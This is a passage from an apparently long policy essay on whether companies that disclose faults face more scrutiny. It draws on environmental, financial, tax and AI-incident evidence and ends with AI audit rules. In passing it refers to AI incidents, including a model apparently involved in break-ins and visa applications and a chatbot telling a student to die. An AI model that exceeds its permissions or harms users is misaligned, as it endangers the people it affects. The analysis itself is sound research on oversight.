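8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent danger and broke no order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction. The EPA generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, although individual managers can still face charges. The agency reserves the right to recover whatever the company saved through the violation, so that nobody can profit by breaking a rule and then confessing. The EPA was still offering the full waiver about 25 years later (EPA, 2021).

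The waiver can be worth a lot. The telephone company GTE reported that it had failed hundreds of times to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, GTE had saved only $52,264 by not complying, and the EPA waived a $2.38 million penalty.

OpenAI would probably not have qualified under similar rules for the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Anthropic would have had a better chance with its break-ins, because the two victims it had reached hadn't noticed them. Both companies might have failed the condition about serious harm, but by the EPA's own count, it refused relief on those grounds fewer than a dozen times in 25 years. In one of those cases a neighbourhood was evacuated, and in another an employee died. Companies with very serious violations may not have applied.

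The EPA did not promise to inspect self-reporters less often. In 1986 it had described a promise to forgo inspections as "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Its staff disagreed about how to interpret a self-report. A former EPA attorney told the researchers Michael Toffel and Jodi Short that the agency tended to treat self-reports as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. If most inspectors had agreed with him, self-reporting would have led to more inspections.

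### Inspections after a confession

Comparing companies that report their own violations with those that don't would give the wrong answer, because companies tend to self-report when they are already under scrutiny. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, cite their own earlier finding that facilities were more likely to self-report after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when an EPA programme had targeted them. In one such programme, the EPA invited small steel mills to report their violations before it began inspecting them more often.

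Suppose inspectors visited a group of factories twice a year before the factories reported themselves and 1.5 times a year afterwards, while visits to similar factories that did not report themselves fell from two a year to 1.8. Reporting would have reduced inspections by about 17%, even though the self-reporters were still inspected three times as often as the average factory in the country, which got one visit every two years.

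The real estimate was also 17%. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Toffel and Short matched each self-reporter with facilities in the same industry that had not reported themselves and had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. Toffel and Short followed the facilities for up to five years after the report and controlled for other things that attract inspectors, such as new violations and the time since the last visit.

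They also counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that had to report them.

| Change after self-reporting, relative to matched facilities | All self-reporters | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |
| Accidental toxic releases per year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

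When facilities disclosed violations, inspectors rewarded those with clean records, meaning no citations in the year of the disclosure or the two years before. They treated the others as before, and they didn't visit either group more often. Inspectors seem to have interpreted a disclosure according to what they already thought of the company.

The final version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations. Those companies' compliance and environmental performance improved, so Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had earned the lighter enforcement.

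The improvement may not have come from self-reporting. A new manager who took pollution seriously might have reported old violations and replaced leaky tanks in the same year, and matching on past inspections wouldn't reveal that. This is less of a problem for the finding about inspectors, because the agency did not punish the companies with extra audits, whatever made them improve. Inspections also followed the same trend in both groups before the self-reporters came forward, which makes it less likely that inspectors were already losing interest in them.

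### A larger estimate from hazardous waste

Sarah Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) found a much bigger reduction. She examined about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste, 325 of which had reported a violation in 2001. She estimated that reporting cut a facility's chance of an inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average, and by even more for a typical facility.

| Typical facility | All facilities | No violations in five years | At least one violation in five years |
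|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection without a self-report | 1.87% | 1.57% | 15.33% |
| Chance of inspection after a self-report | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

Stafford concluded that facilities with poor records benefited most from disclosing violations, whereas Toffel and Short found no benefit for them. The conflict is partly about how to measure the benefit. In Stafford's study, the chance of inspection fell by about ten times as many percentage points for facilities with poor records as for those with good ones, but it fell by more than 90% in both groups, so the proportional benefit was about equal. The two studies still disagree about whether facilities with poor records benefit at all. They covered different laws, and Stafford looked only at the following year, when any goodwill from disclosing was probably strongest.

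Her estimate also depends on a questionable assumption. To separate the effect of self-reporting from other differences between companies that do and don't self-report, she used the fact that some states protect self-reporters from civil penalties. This protection should make companies more willing to report themselves without affecting whom inspectors want to visit. But in her own results, inspections were less common in states with laws encouraging self-policing and in states with laws keeping audits confidential. If inspections were also less common in states with immunity laws, she would have credited some of that difference to self-reporting. She checked for this in a simpler model and found no significant effect. But with only 325 self-reporters, the direction of her result is more reliable than its size, and Toffel and Short's 17% is probably the safer figure.

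### Rewards for making a pledge

Companies that only promised to do better also seem to have received gentler treatment. In 1991 the EPA began inviting companies to join its 33/50 program and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Over the next few years it invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 accepted. Each had to file a plan but did not have to carry it out.

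The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement and companies that declined would get no special scrutiny. Innes and Sam (2008) tested this claim in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, using data on 319 companies and their 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They found that regulators did relax their scrutiny of participants, and that companies joined partly because they expected this.

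Participants reduced their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while other companies reduced theirs by 43%. The participants might have made larger cuts even without the program. Innes and Sam found that the program did reduce pollution, but they note that the effect disappeared in another study once the analysis accounted for the general trend over time.

The 33/50 program is more like an AI company's published safety framework than an incident report, because companies described their plans without admitting to any violations. Disclosing plans and admitting violations both led to less scrutiny from the EPA, although it had not promised this for either.

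### The small size of most confessions

Most of the violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that 91.5% concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% of the violations that the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement. The average fine for a self-reported violation, before any reduction, was $5,674, while the average in cases that the EPA found and handled without going to court was $17,800.

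Three of the 137 cases, including GTE's, account for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 self-reported violations. The conditions for relief raise the share of paperwork violations in the total, because a company can't get relief for illegal emissions that a legally required monitor has detected, or for anything that caused serious harm.

The design of the fine may explain much of the rest, as Pfaff and Sanchirico show with a simple calculation. In it, F is the total fine, x is the share of F that is punishment, and p is the chance that the EPA will discover the violation itself. A company that confesses pays (1 − x)F, because the EPA waives only the punishment, while one that stays silent expects to pay pF. Confessing is therefore cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p.

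Punishment made up about 98% of GTE's fine, so confessing made sense if the chance of discovery was more than about 2%. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not installing a filter might face a fine that was only half punishment, and would do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above 50%. This threshold depends only on the share of the fine that is punishment, so a larger fine doesn't make confession more attractive unless that share also rises.

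Few facilities faced close to a 50% risk. Nearly 90% of those in Stafford's data had gone five years without a hazardous waste inspection. In 2001, only about 5 in 10,000 facilities reported a violation, while inspectors found violations at about 1 in 100 of all facilities, even though they visited only 3%. Facilities that had not been inspected were less likely to report their own violations. Most companies evidently thought it safe enough not to report, even though the agency's offer was generous and there was no sign that it punished those who accepted.

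The inspection studies provide limited evidence about AI because the violations that companies disclosed were minor. Inspectors were lenient with companies that had mostly lost forms or failed to file them. They might have reacted very differently to a company that admitted to something like Anthropic's break-ins.

Companies could also abuse the EPA's leniency. Stafford warns that a company might report a trivial violation, then commit worse ones while it faces few inspections. The fall in accidental releases suggests that self-reporters with clean records didn't generally do this, at least with air pollution. But companies with poor records would be the most likely to try it, and Toffel and Short found no improvement among them.

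### Activists and the press

Activists have less reason than the EPA to be lenient with companies that disclose. An EPA inspector who skips a well-run factory can spend the day at a worse one. A campaign group doesn't have to cover every company, and it may get more attention by criticising one that claims to be good. The standard example is the activists who mocked BP and focused less on Exxon.

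*Good Firms, Good Targets* (2015), by Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, reports that among large companies, activists were more likely to target those with good reputations and those that publicised their good works. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's assumption that activists target companies that boast. But a company can have a good reputation and publish almost nothing about its factories. Famous companies also attract more press coverage, which helps a campaign whether or not they have disclosed anything.

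Innes and Sam found evidence that the threat of a boycott encouraged companies to join the 33/50 program, which meant making a public commitment instead of keeping quiet. None of the companies in their sample had faced a boycott, so they used campaigns against other products in the same industry to measure the threat.

Other companies have understated their environmental achievements. In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon (2015) compared the cuts in greenhouse gases that American electricity companies claimed with the cuts they had made. Some companies exaggerated, but others claimed less than they had achieved, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwash". This was more likely among companies with low profits in deregulated markets. Kim and Lyon's explanation is that these companies didn't want shareholders to think they were wasting money on the environment. Such understatement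 would reduce transparency even without pressure from auditors or activists.

A more recent version of this behaviour is "greenhushing", in which companies set climate targets but don't advertise them. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. These companies may fear accusations of greenwashing, but they may also be following legal advice or avoiding hostility from politicians who oppose climate policy. South Pole has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells help with climate plans. A survey of intentions also can't show whether companies would have publicised their targets if criticism had been unlikely.

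### Scrutiny that reduced selective disclosure

Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) found a more encouraging effect of public pressure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*. They studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, measuring whether companies reported their minor environmental harms and left out the serious ones.

Suppose a company causes ten kinds of environmental damage and publishes figures for nine of them. If the tenth accounts for 80% of the total damage, the company has disclosed only 20% of it while appearing 90% transparent. An AI developer could similarly publish dozens of favourable test results and omit the one that worried its staff.

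The most damaging companies disclosed less selectively than others, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms. This is evidence against the idea that companies generally respond to outside pressure by hiding their worst results. It isn't conclusive, because a company that published nothing would also have a gap of zero. A smaller gap could therefore mean that pressure made companies more honest, or that it made some of them go silent, as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts.

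Campaigners can also penalize companies for not disclosing. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies on behalf of investors, sends out standard questionnaires and gives an F to companies that don't provide enough information. In its Non-Disclosure Campaign, investors write directly to companies that have ignored earlier requests. CDP says companies the investors contact are about twice as likely to disclose as those they don't. The investors choose which companies to contact, so they may pick some that were already close to disclosing. Still, the campaign reverses the usual incentive, because a company can avoid the letters by answering the questionnaire.

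CDP sends its questions to a known list of companies, so it can see which ones haven't replied. A journalist looking for a pollution story, by contrast, usually starts with what companies have published.

### Inspectors and activists in AI

The AI auditors most like the EPA are government regulators that can fine companies and will deal with the same companies for years. An agency enforcing the laws in California or Illinois could spend less time on developers that report their own failures. The FTC could too, although its first document demands went to the two companies that had reported serious failures. If the FTC treats companies with clean records the way EPA inspectors did, those that report their failures should eventually face fewer demands than those that don't.

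Regulatory powers alone aren't enough to produce the EPA's results. New York City's consumer protection department can fine employers, but it reviewed only those that had published their hiring audits, and it had no list of the others. The EPA had records of hundreds of thousands of facilities, including those that had never disclosed a violation, so its inspectors could visit other facilities when a company reported its own violations.

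Journalists, academics and watchdogs such as the Midas Project are more like the activists than like regulators. They can't reduce a fine, and a company that admits a fault gives them something to publish. The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model owed the city an accurate report, but its openness gave them no reason to leave it alone.

Some outside groups are more like CDP. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored some developers that refused to take part, and a developer can't avoid Gray Swan's safety tests by publishing less. Both groups criticize companies whether or not they disclose, though they offer no leniency to those that do.

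A company that publicly reports its own problems faces scrutiny from both officials and reporters. Most facilities that used the Audit Policy dealt mainly with the EPA, and few reporters cared about their missing forms. Even if officials had asked Anthropic fewer questions as a reward for reporting its model's visa applications, reporters would still have written about the applications.

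## Evidence from financial disclosure

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to publish some of their own weaknesses, and investors who read these disclosures may sue. This makes financial disclosure a harder test than the EPA's Audit Policy, which offered reduced penalties to companies that reported their own violations to a single agency. Researchers can also study a large group of companies with similar faults, only some of which had warned the public.

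### Reporting a material weakness

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Under Section 404, a company's managers must state in each annual report whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on whether the controls work.

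A material weakness is a flaw in a company's financial controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error reaching its published accounts. A restatement is a correction to published accounts. For example, a retailer that never counts the stock in its warehouses has a material weakness, even if its figures happen to be right. If it later discovers that missing stock had inflated its profits by $20 million, it must issue a restatement. Section 404 is meant to let investors know about the stock-counting problem before a restatement.

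*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examines companies that had restated their accounts because of weak controls, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report. Only 32.4% had reported one while their accounts were wrong, and this share fell over time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

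Some of these companies may not have known about the problem, but Rice and Weber also found signs that incentives affected reporting. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from outsiders, were large, or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health or had recently changed their managers or auditor.

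A weakness can also suggest fraud, not just careless bookkeeping. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) described research by Ege and others that linked company-wide weaknesses to later revelations of fraud. Ege thought this might explain why some companies were reluctant to report such weaknesses.

### What happened to the companies that gave a warning

In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) studied whether companies were penalized for not reporting material weaknesses in their internal controls. They examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before restating and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 reported one when they restated.

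Rice and colleagues found no evidence that the silent companies faced more penalties. The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse.

| After the restatement | How much more likely if the company had reported a weakness | Extra cases among the 134, if these are percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders bring a class action | 5–10% | 7–13 |
| Chief executive or finance chief leaves within a year | 15–26% | 20–35 |
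| Company changes its auditor | 6–9% | 8–12 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes action | About 6% | About 8 |

The percentages come from the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, which doesn't specify whether they are percentage points or proportional increases. If shareholders sued 20% of the silent companies, an increase of 10 percentage points would mean they sued 30% of the others, while a proportional increase of 10% would mean they sued only 22%.

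Percentage points seem much more likely. With groups of 134 and 525 companies and a lawsuit rate of around 20%, chance alone would often produce a gap of about four points, so Rice and colleagues could hardly have detected a difference of one or two points.

Their explanation is that disclosing a weakness makes it harder for managers to claim ignorance later. Investors who sue over false accounts have to show that the company intended to mislead them, as the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* explains. If the retailer's managers have signed a statement saying that nobody counts the stock properly, they can't plausibly claim that the missing stock surprised them, as they could if they had disclosed nothing.

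This is evidence of a disclosure penalty, because the companies in both groups had similar faults. Rice and colleagues controlled for the size of the accounting error, how long it lasted, how the stock market reacted to the restatement, and other factors. The pattern remained when they looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting, where silence should have looked most suspicious. The evidence on SEC action was weaker than the evidence on lawsuits and departures.

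AI developers run a similar legal risk when they disclose a danger that later harms a customer, but lawsuits over harmful products work differently from lawsuits over false financial accounts. A customer doesn't always have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and the company may be able to defend itself by showing that it gave a clear warning.

### Reasons to doubt the penalty

The companies that reported weaknesses may have been in more trouble to begin with. Rice and Weber had earlier found that these companies tended to be in poor financial health, and struggling companies often replace their managers and attract lawsuits anyway. The adjustments for the size and length of the error may not have fully removed this difference.

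The sample also leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate their accounts. Suppose 2,000 companies have equally weak controls, and half report the weakness. Investors pressure those companies into fixing their controls sooner, so only 100 of them restate, compared with 200 of the companies that didn't report.

| | Reported the weakness | Stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
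| Companies with weak controls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Companies that later restate | 100 | 200 |
| Share of restating companies that shareholders sue | 30% | 20% |
| Lawsuits | 30 | 40 |

A study of only the 300 restating companies would find that reporting a weakness raised the risk of a lawsuit by ten percentage points. Across all 2,000 companies, however, reporting reduced the number of lawsuits by a quarter. This example assumes that reporting halves the number of restatements, which may be optimistic, but the reporting companies would still face fewer lawsuits if it prevented just over a third of restatements. Rice and Weber acknowledged in their earlier work that results from restating companies might not apply to companies whose weak controls never lead to a restatement.

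When a company restates its accounts, investors don't seem to give it much credit for having warned them about weak internal controls. *Investor reactions to restatements conditional on disclosure of internal control weaknesses* found that the share prices of companies that had reported these weaknesses on time still fell, relative to what overall market movements would predict, in the three days around the restatement announcement. The paper suggests that the warning and the restatement together convinced investors that the controls really were bad.

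A company that reports weaknesses in its controls may also pay more to raise money. The SEC and other supporters of Section 404 argued that it would eventually make capital cheaper by increasing investors' trust in company accounts. *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity* found that companies reporting material weaknesses had a marginally higher cost of equity, meaning their shareholders expected a slightly higher return for the risk. The poor financial health of many of these companies could explain a difference that small. Any benefit from greater trust in published accounts would also go partly to companies that don't report their weaknesses, since investors can't tell which of the companies claiming effective controls have them.

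### Whether disclosure attracts lawsuits

Companies have long argued about whether to announce bad news early. Warning investors about poor results might reduce the shock and discourage them from suing, or it might alert their lawyers to a possible case. Some earlier studies found that warnings triggered lawsuits.

Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?*, suspected that those studies had confused cause and effect. A company that expects a lawsuit has a good reason to issue a warning. If investors then sue because of the poor results, a simple comparison will make the warning look like the cause. Field and colleagues jointly estimated the effect of lawsuit risk on disclosure and the effect of disclosure on lawsuit risk. They found no evidence that disclosure triggered lawsuits, and some evidence that it deterred certain types.

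In 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act to get weak cases dismissed early. Investors who sue now have to identify each misleading statement and give strong grounds for believing that managers knew it was misleading. They must do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they rely heavily on what the company has said in public. The Act also created a safe harbor, or legal protection, for forecasts and other statements about the future.

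In *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), Joshua Cutler, Angela Davis and Kyle Peterson summarised their study of companies sued under these rules. They counted each company's press releases and conference calls during the period in dispute. Companies with more of these disclosures were less likely to get the case dismissed, and nearly all the cases that weren't dismissed ended in a settlement. In lawsuits from before the Act, they found no significant relationship between the number of disclosures and dismissal.

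These results don't necessarily show the effects of honesty, because a cheerful press release about record sales counts as much as an admission of failure and may be more useful to a plaintiff. Cutler and colleagues point out that American law rarely requires a company to speak outside compulsory filings. If a company announces strong earnings and hides related bad news, investors can argue that the announcement was misleading, but they probably can't if it announces neither. Lyon and Maxwell's activist gives companies the same incentive to say nothing.

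Statements about the future, by contrast, made a bad outcome in court less likely. This fits the legal protection the Act gave them, and suggests that a well-designed safe harbor can make speaking openly less risky. Proposals for safe harbors in AI research rely on a similar idea.

Reducing the risk of lawsuits can also make companies less open, though. Research in *The Accounting Review* found that when the risk of litigation fell, companies became less likely to publish earnings forecasts and published them less often. One explanation is that the fear of being sued for hiding bad news gives managers a reason to disclose it early, and that reason weakens when the risk falls.

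### What companies do after a lawsuit

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, provide some of the clearest evidence of retreat, the last link in the chain. They studied companies involved in 827 class actions about disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After being sued, these companies told investors less than before, although a company sued for misleading investors might be expected to tell them more.

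In *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, Lowry accepted that the decline looked robust but questioned what it meant. Rogers and Van Buskirk think managers believed their disclosures had helped bring on the lawsuit. But many companies that face such lawsuits have just had an unpleasant business surprise, and may find it harder to make precise forecasts for a while. The lawsuits also accused companies of misleading investors, so this evidence can't show how a company would react to criticism of a truthful disclosure.

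Companies can also keep disclosing bad news but make it harder for investors to use in a lawsuit. *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk* (Furchtgott and Partnoy, 2012) examined restatements and other filings by more than 1,600 companies between 2003 and 2009. It found that some managers announced restatements alongside other news to reduce the risk of litigation, especially after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for investors to prove what had caused their losses. If a company announces a restatement and disappointing sales on the same morning, investors will struggle to show which one made the share price fall.

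### Listing doubtful tax claims for the tax authority

Tax disclosure is a closer parallel to opening a system to an auditor. Large companies often claim tax benefits that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might reject. Since 2007, American accounting rules have required them to set money aside for these uncertain claims and publish the total, known as a reserve. Companies worried that this would give the IRS a "roadmap" for its audits. *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves* (Manlove, 2025) cites a finding by Bozanic and colleagues that the IRS then started giving more attention to companies' annual reports.

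The published totals did little to show auditors where to look, because they combined claims from different countries and years. IRS staff were spending up to a quarter of their audit time looking for issues. In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a confidential form on which companies with at least $100 million in assets had to describe their uncertain federal tax claims. With rare exceptions, they had to list a claim only if they had recorded a reserve for it.

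Suppose a company claims a $10 million tax credit for research and thinks it may have to repay $3 million. If it records a $3 million reserve, it has to describe the claim on a form it files with the IRS. If it can convince its accounting auditor that the claim is strong enough to need no reserve, it can leave the claim off that form and still take the $10 million.

Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, used confidential tax returns to check what companies did as well as what they reported. After the form was introduced, companies recorded smaller reserves but didn't claim fewer tax benefits. In an earlier summary, Towery reported that reserves fell even further at companies under continual IRS audit, which could be fairly sure that an auditor would read the form.

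Manlove gives a more favourable interpretation of this apparent retreat from disclosure in response to an audit threat. Before the form, companies set aside too much, and only 24% to 48% of their reserves went to settlements with tax authorities. Afterwards this proportion rose by 21% to 28% relative to the average, which would take a company from 40% to about 50%. Companies also documented their claims better, which reduced uncertainty about some of them. The reserves that investors saw became more accurate, even though the companies' main motive may have been to keep claims off the form.

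Both accounts can be true, since companies changed how they classified their tax claims without becoming less aggressive. An AI developer that has to publish only the risks it rates as serious could likewise change its ratings without changing the model. If it had previously exaggerated the risks out of caution, the new ratings might be more accurate.

### Warnings about AI in company filings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 listed companies and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

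A generic warning may still help a company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) reports a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. These companies were rewarded for disclosure, unlike those that had reported material weaknesses. This may be because reporting a material weakness admits an existing fault, while a warning such as "our chatbot might give wrong answers" does not.

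If vague warnings benefit companies and have little downside, every company will publish them, and investors will no longer learn anything from them. Something like this seems to have happened with cybersecurity. Companies that warned of security risks used to be more likely to have a breach later, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began publishing warnings regardless of their risk.

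Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. In half the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of technical failures, such as security flaws and false information, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second.

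The gaps may have more to do with money than with fear of auditors. Companies have to tell investors only about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and damage to Turkish journalism may cost Alphabet nothing. Companies have also become more forthcoming overall. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in their disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

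Warning about a type of risk is much easier than admitting that it has happened. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, to 21 listed American companies. It then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the SEC from the 12 months after each incident.

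| Most specific information in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal case or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check for missed disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents from the bottom two rows and found none.

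The four incidents that companies did identify had mostly become too expensive or too public to leave out. Zillow reported losing about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy homes. Two incidents involved General Motors, which reported a $478 million charge connected with its driverless car company, Cruise. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta.

The other companies didn't necessarily break any rules. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that many incidents may have been too minor for investors to care about. Alphabet accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents, and a single bad answer from one of its products would hardly affect its profits. During the period, no American rule specifically required listed companies to report AI incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents matter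 to investors, so that companies know what to report.

Journalists had already reported most of these incidents, so leaving them out of the filings didn't keep them secret. But a filing, unlike a news story, is the company's own statement, and investors can quote it in court. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer to omit the incident and tell investors only that AI "could" cause harm.

That wording is itself a legal risk if the harm has already happened because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, describing a past event as only a possibility can mislead investors. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data. A year earlier, the former Yahoo agreed to pay $35 million for failing to disclose a huge security breach. Regulators do sometimes punish nondisclosure, although Rice and colleagues found no sign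 of this among companies with weak accounting controls.

Four cases are too few to show whether companies that identify an AI incident suffer more than those that stay vague. Neither set of incidents covers OpenAI or Anthropic, because they weren't yet filing regular reports with the SEC. Yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample except Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues have published their data and suggest that researchers connect it to lawsuits, fines and share prices. That would allow a comparison like Rice and colleagues' for AI incidents, if enough companies start to identify them.

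## Audit rules that reach systems whose owners stay silent

Staying silent protects a company from auditors who find their targets in published material, as New York City's inspectors did. It protects a company much less from auditors who have a list of every company above a certain size and can demand access to their systems. European and American officials have begun to write rules for this second kind of audit. Researchers have proposed ways to compare audits fairly and to reduce the risks of revealing faults.

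### Europe's powers to demand access

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however little they publish. Researchers can ask these companies for publicly visible information, such as posts and their like counts. Since October 2025 they can also apply to a national regulator for internal data, such as records of what a recommendation algorithm showed people. The regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data secure. It then sends the platform a request, which the platform must answer.

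Platforms object that sharing internal data could reveal trade secrets or help hackers. The Act lets them object, but they must suggest another way for researchers to get what they need, and the regulator decides. Amsterdam found one such way when it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only totals. Raji and colleagues found that all the audit systems they surveyed in other industries gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a facility and inspect its records.

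Critics faulted the Act for giving access to academics but no other outsiders. The final version also lets some non-profit groups request public data, but most journalists can't use either route.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X for three breaches. Two concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The third concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting this data automatically, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

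These cases penalise companies for being closed, but they don't yet show that researchers audit those companies more as a result. Showing that would require a new count of audits, since the one by Urman and colleagues stopped at the end of 2024.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission similar powers over general-purpose AI models, including those behind most chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents and, if those aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, to evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can request API access or the source code, and it must protect trade secrets. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

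The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. In 2025, the Commission said that developers who don't sign may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because its staff will know less about how they are complying. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

If the Commission does what it said it would, companies that tell it less will face more scrutiny, which is the reverse of a penalty for disclosure. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports much the same policy, with inspectors spending most of their time on firms that report nothing. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. Signing the code also doesn't make a company transparent to the public, because much of what signatories provide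 goes only to the Commission.

### Six companies' promise to hire auditors

The White House accord covers several companies that publish very little, but only because they agreed to it. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons.
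2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it reveals.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies set dates for these steps in December. They have until the end of the year to hire the auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so some auditors may start before there are standards to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the board committee's first review by the same January date.

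The Trump AI accord doesn't single out transparent companies. Meta scored low on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 and Nvidia didn't take part, but both have now promised to hire auditors. Amazon, one of the few companies to name its outside evaluators, has made no such promise. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

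Nearly everything about these audits remains voluntary. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company picks its own auditor, and the four commitments don't require anyone to publish the results or specify how much the auditor may see. A company could hire a firm in December, give it access only to a chat window, and send the firm's report to the board. The public would then know no more about that company than before, while a rival that published its audit would give journalists a list of its faults.

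Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The accord acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the steps into law. Illinois has already done so for the largest developers.

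### Stating how much the auditor could see

A reader who knows how thoroughly an auditor examined each company is less likely to take a short list of faults as a sign of a good product. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
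|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
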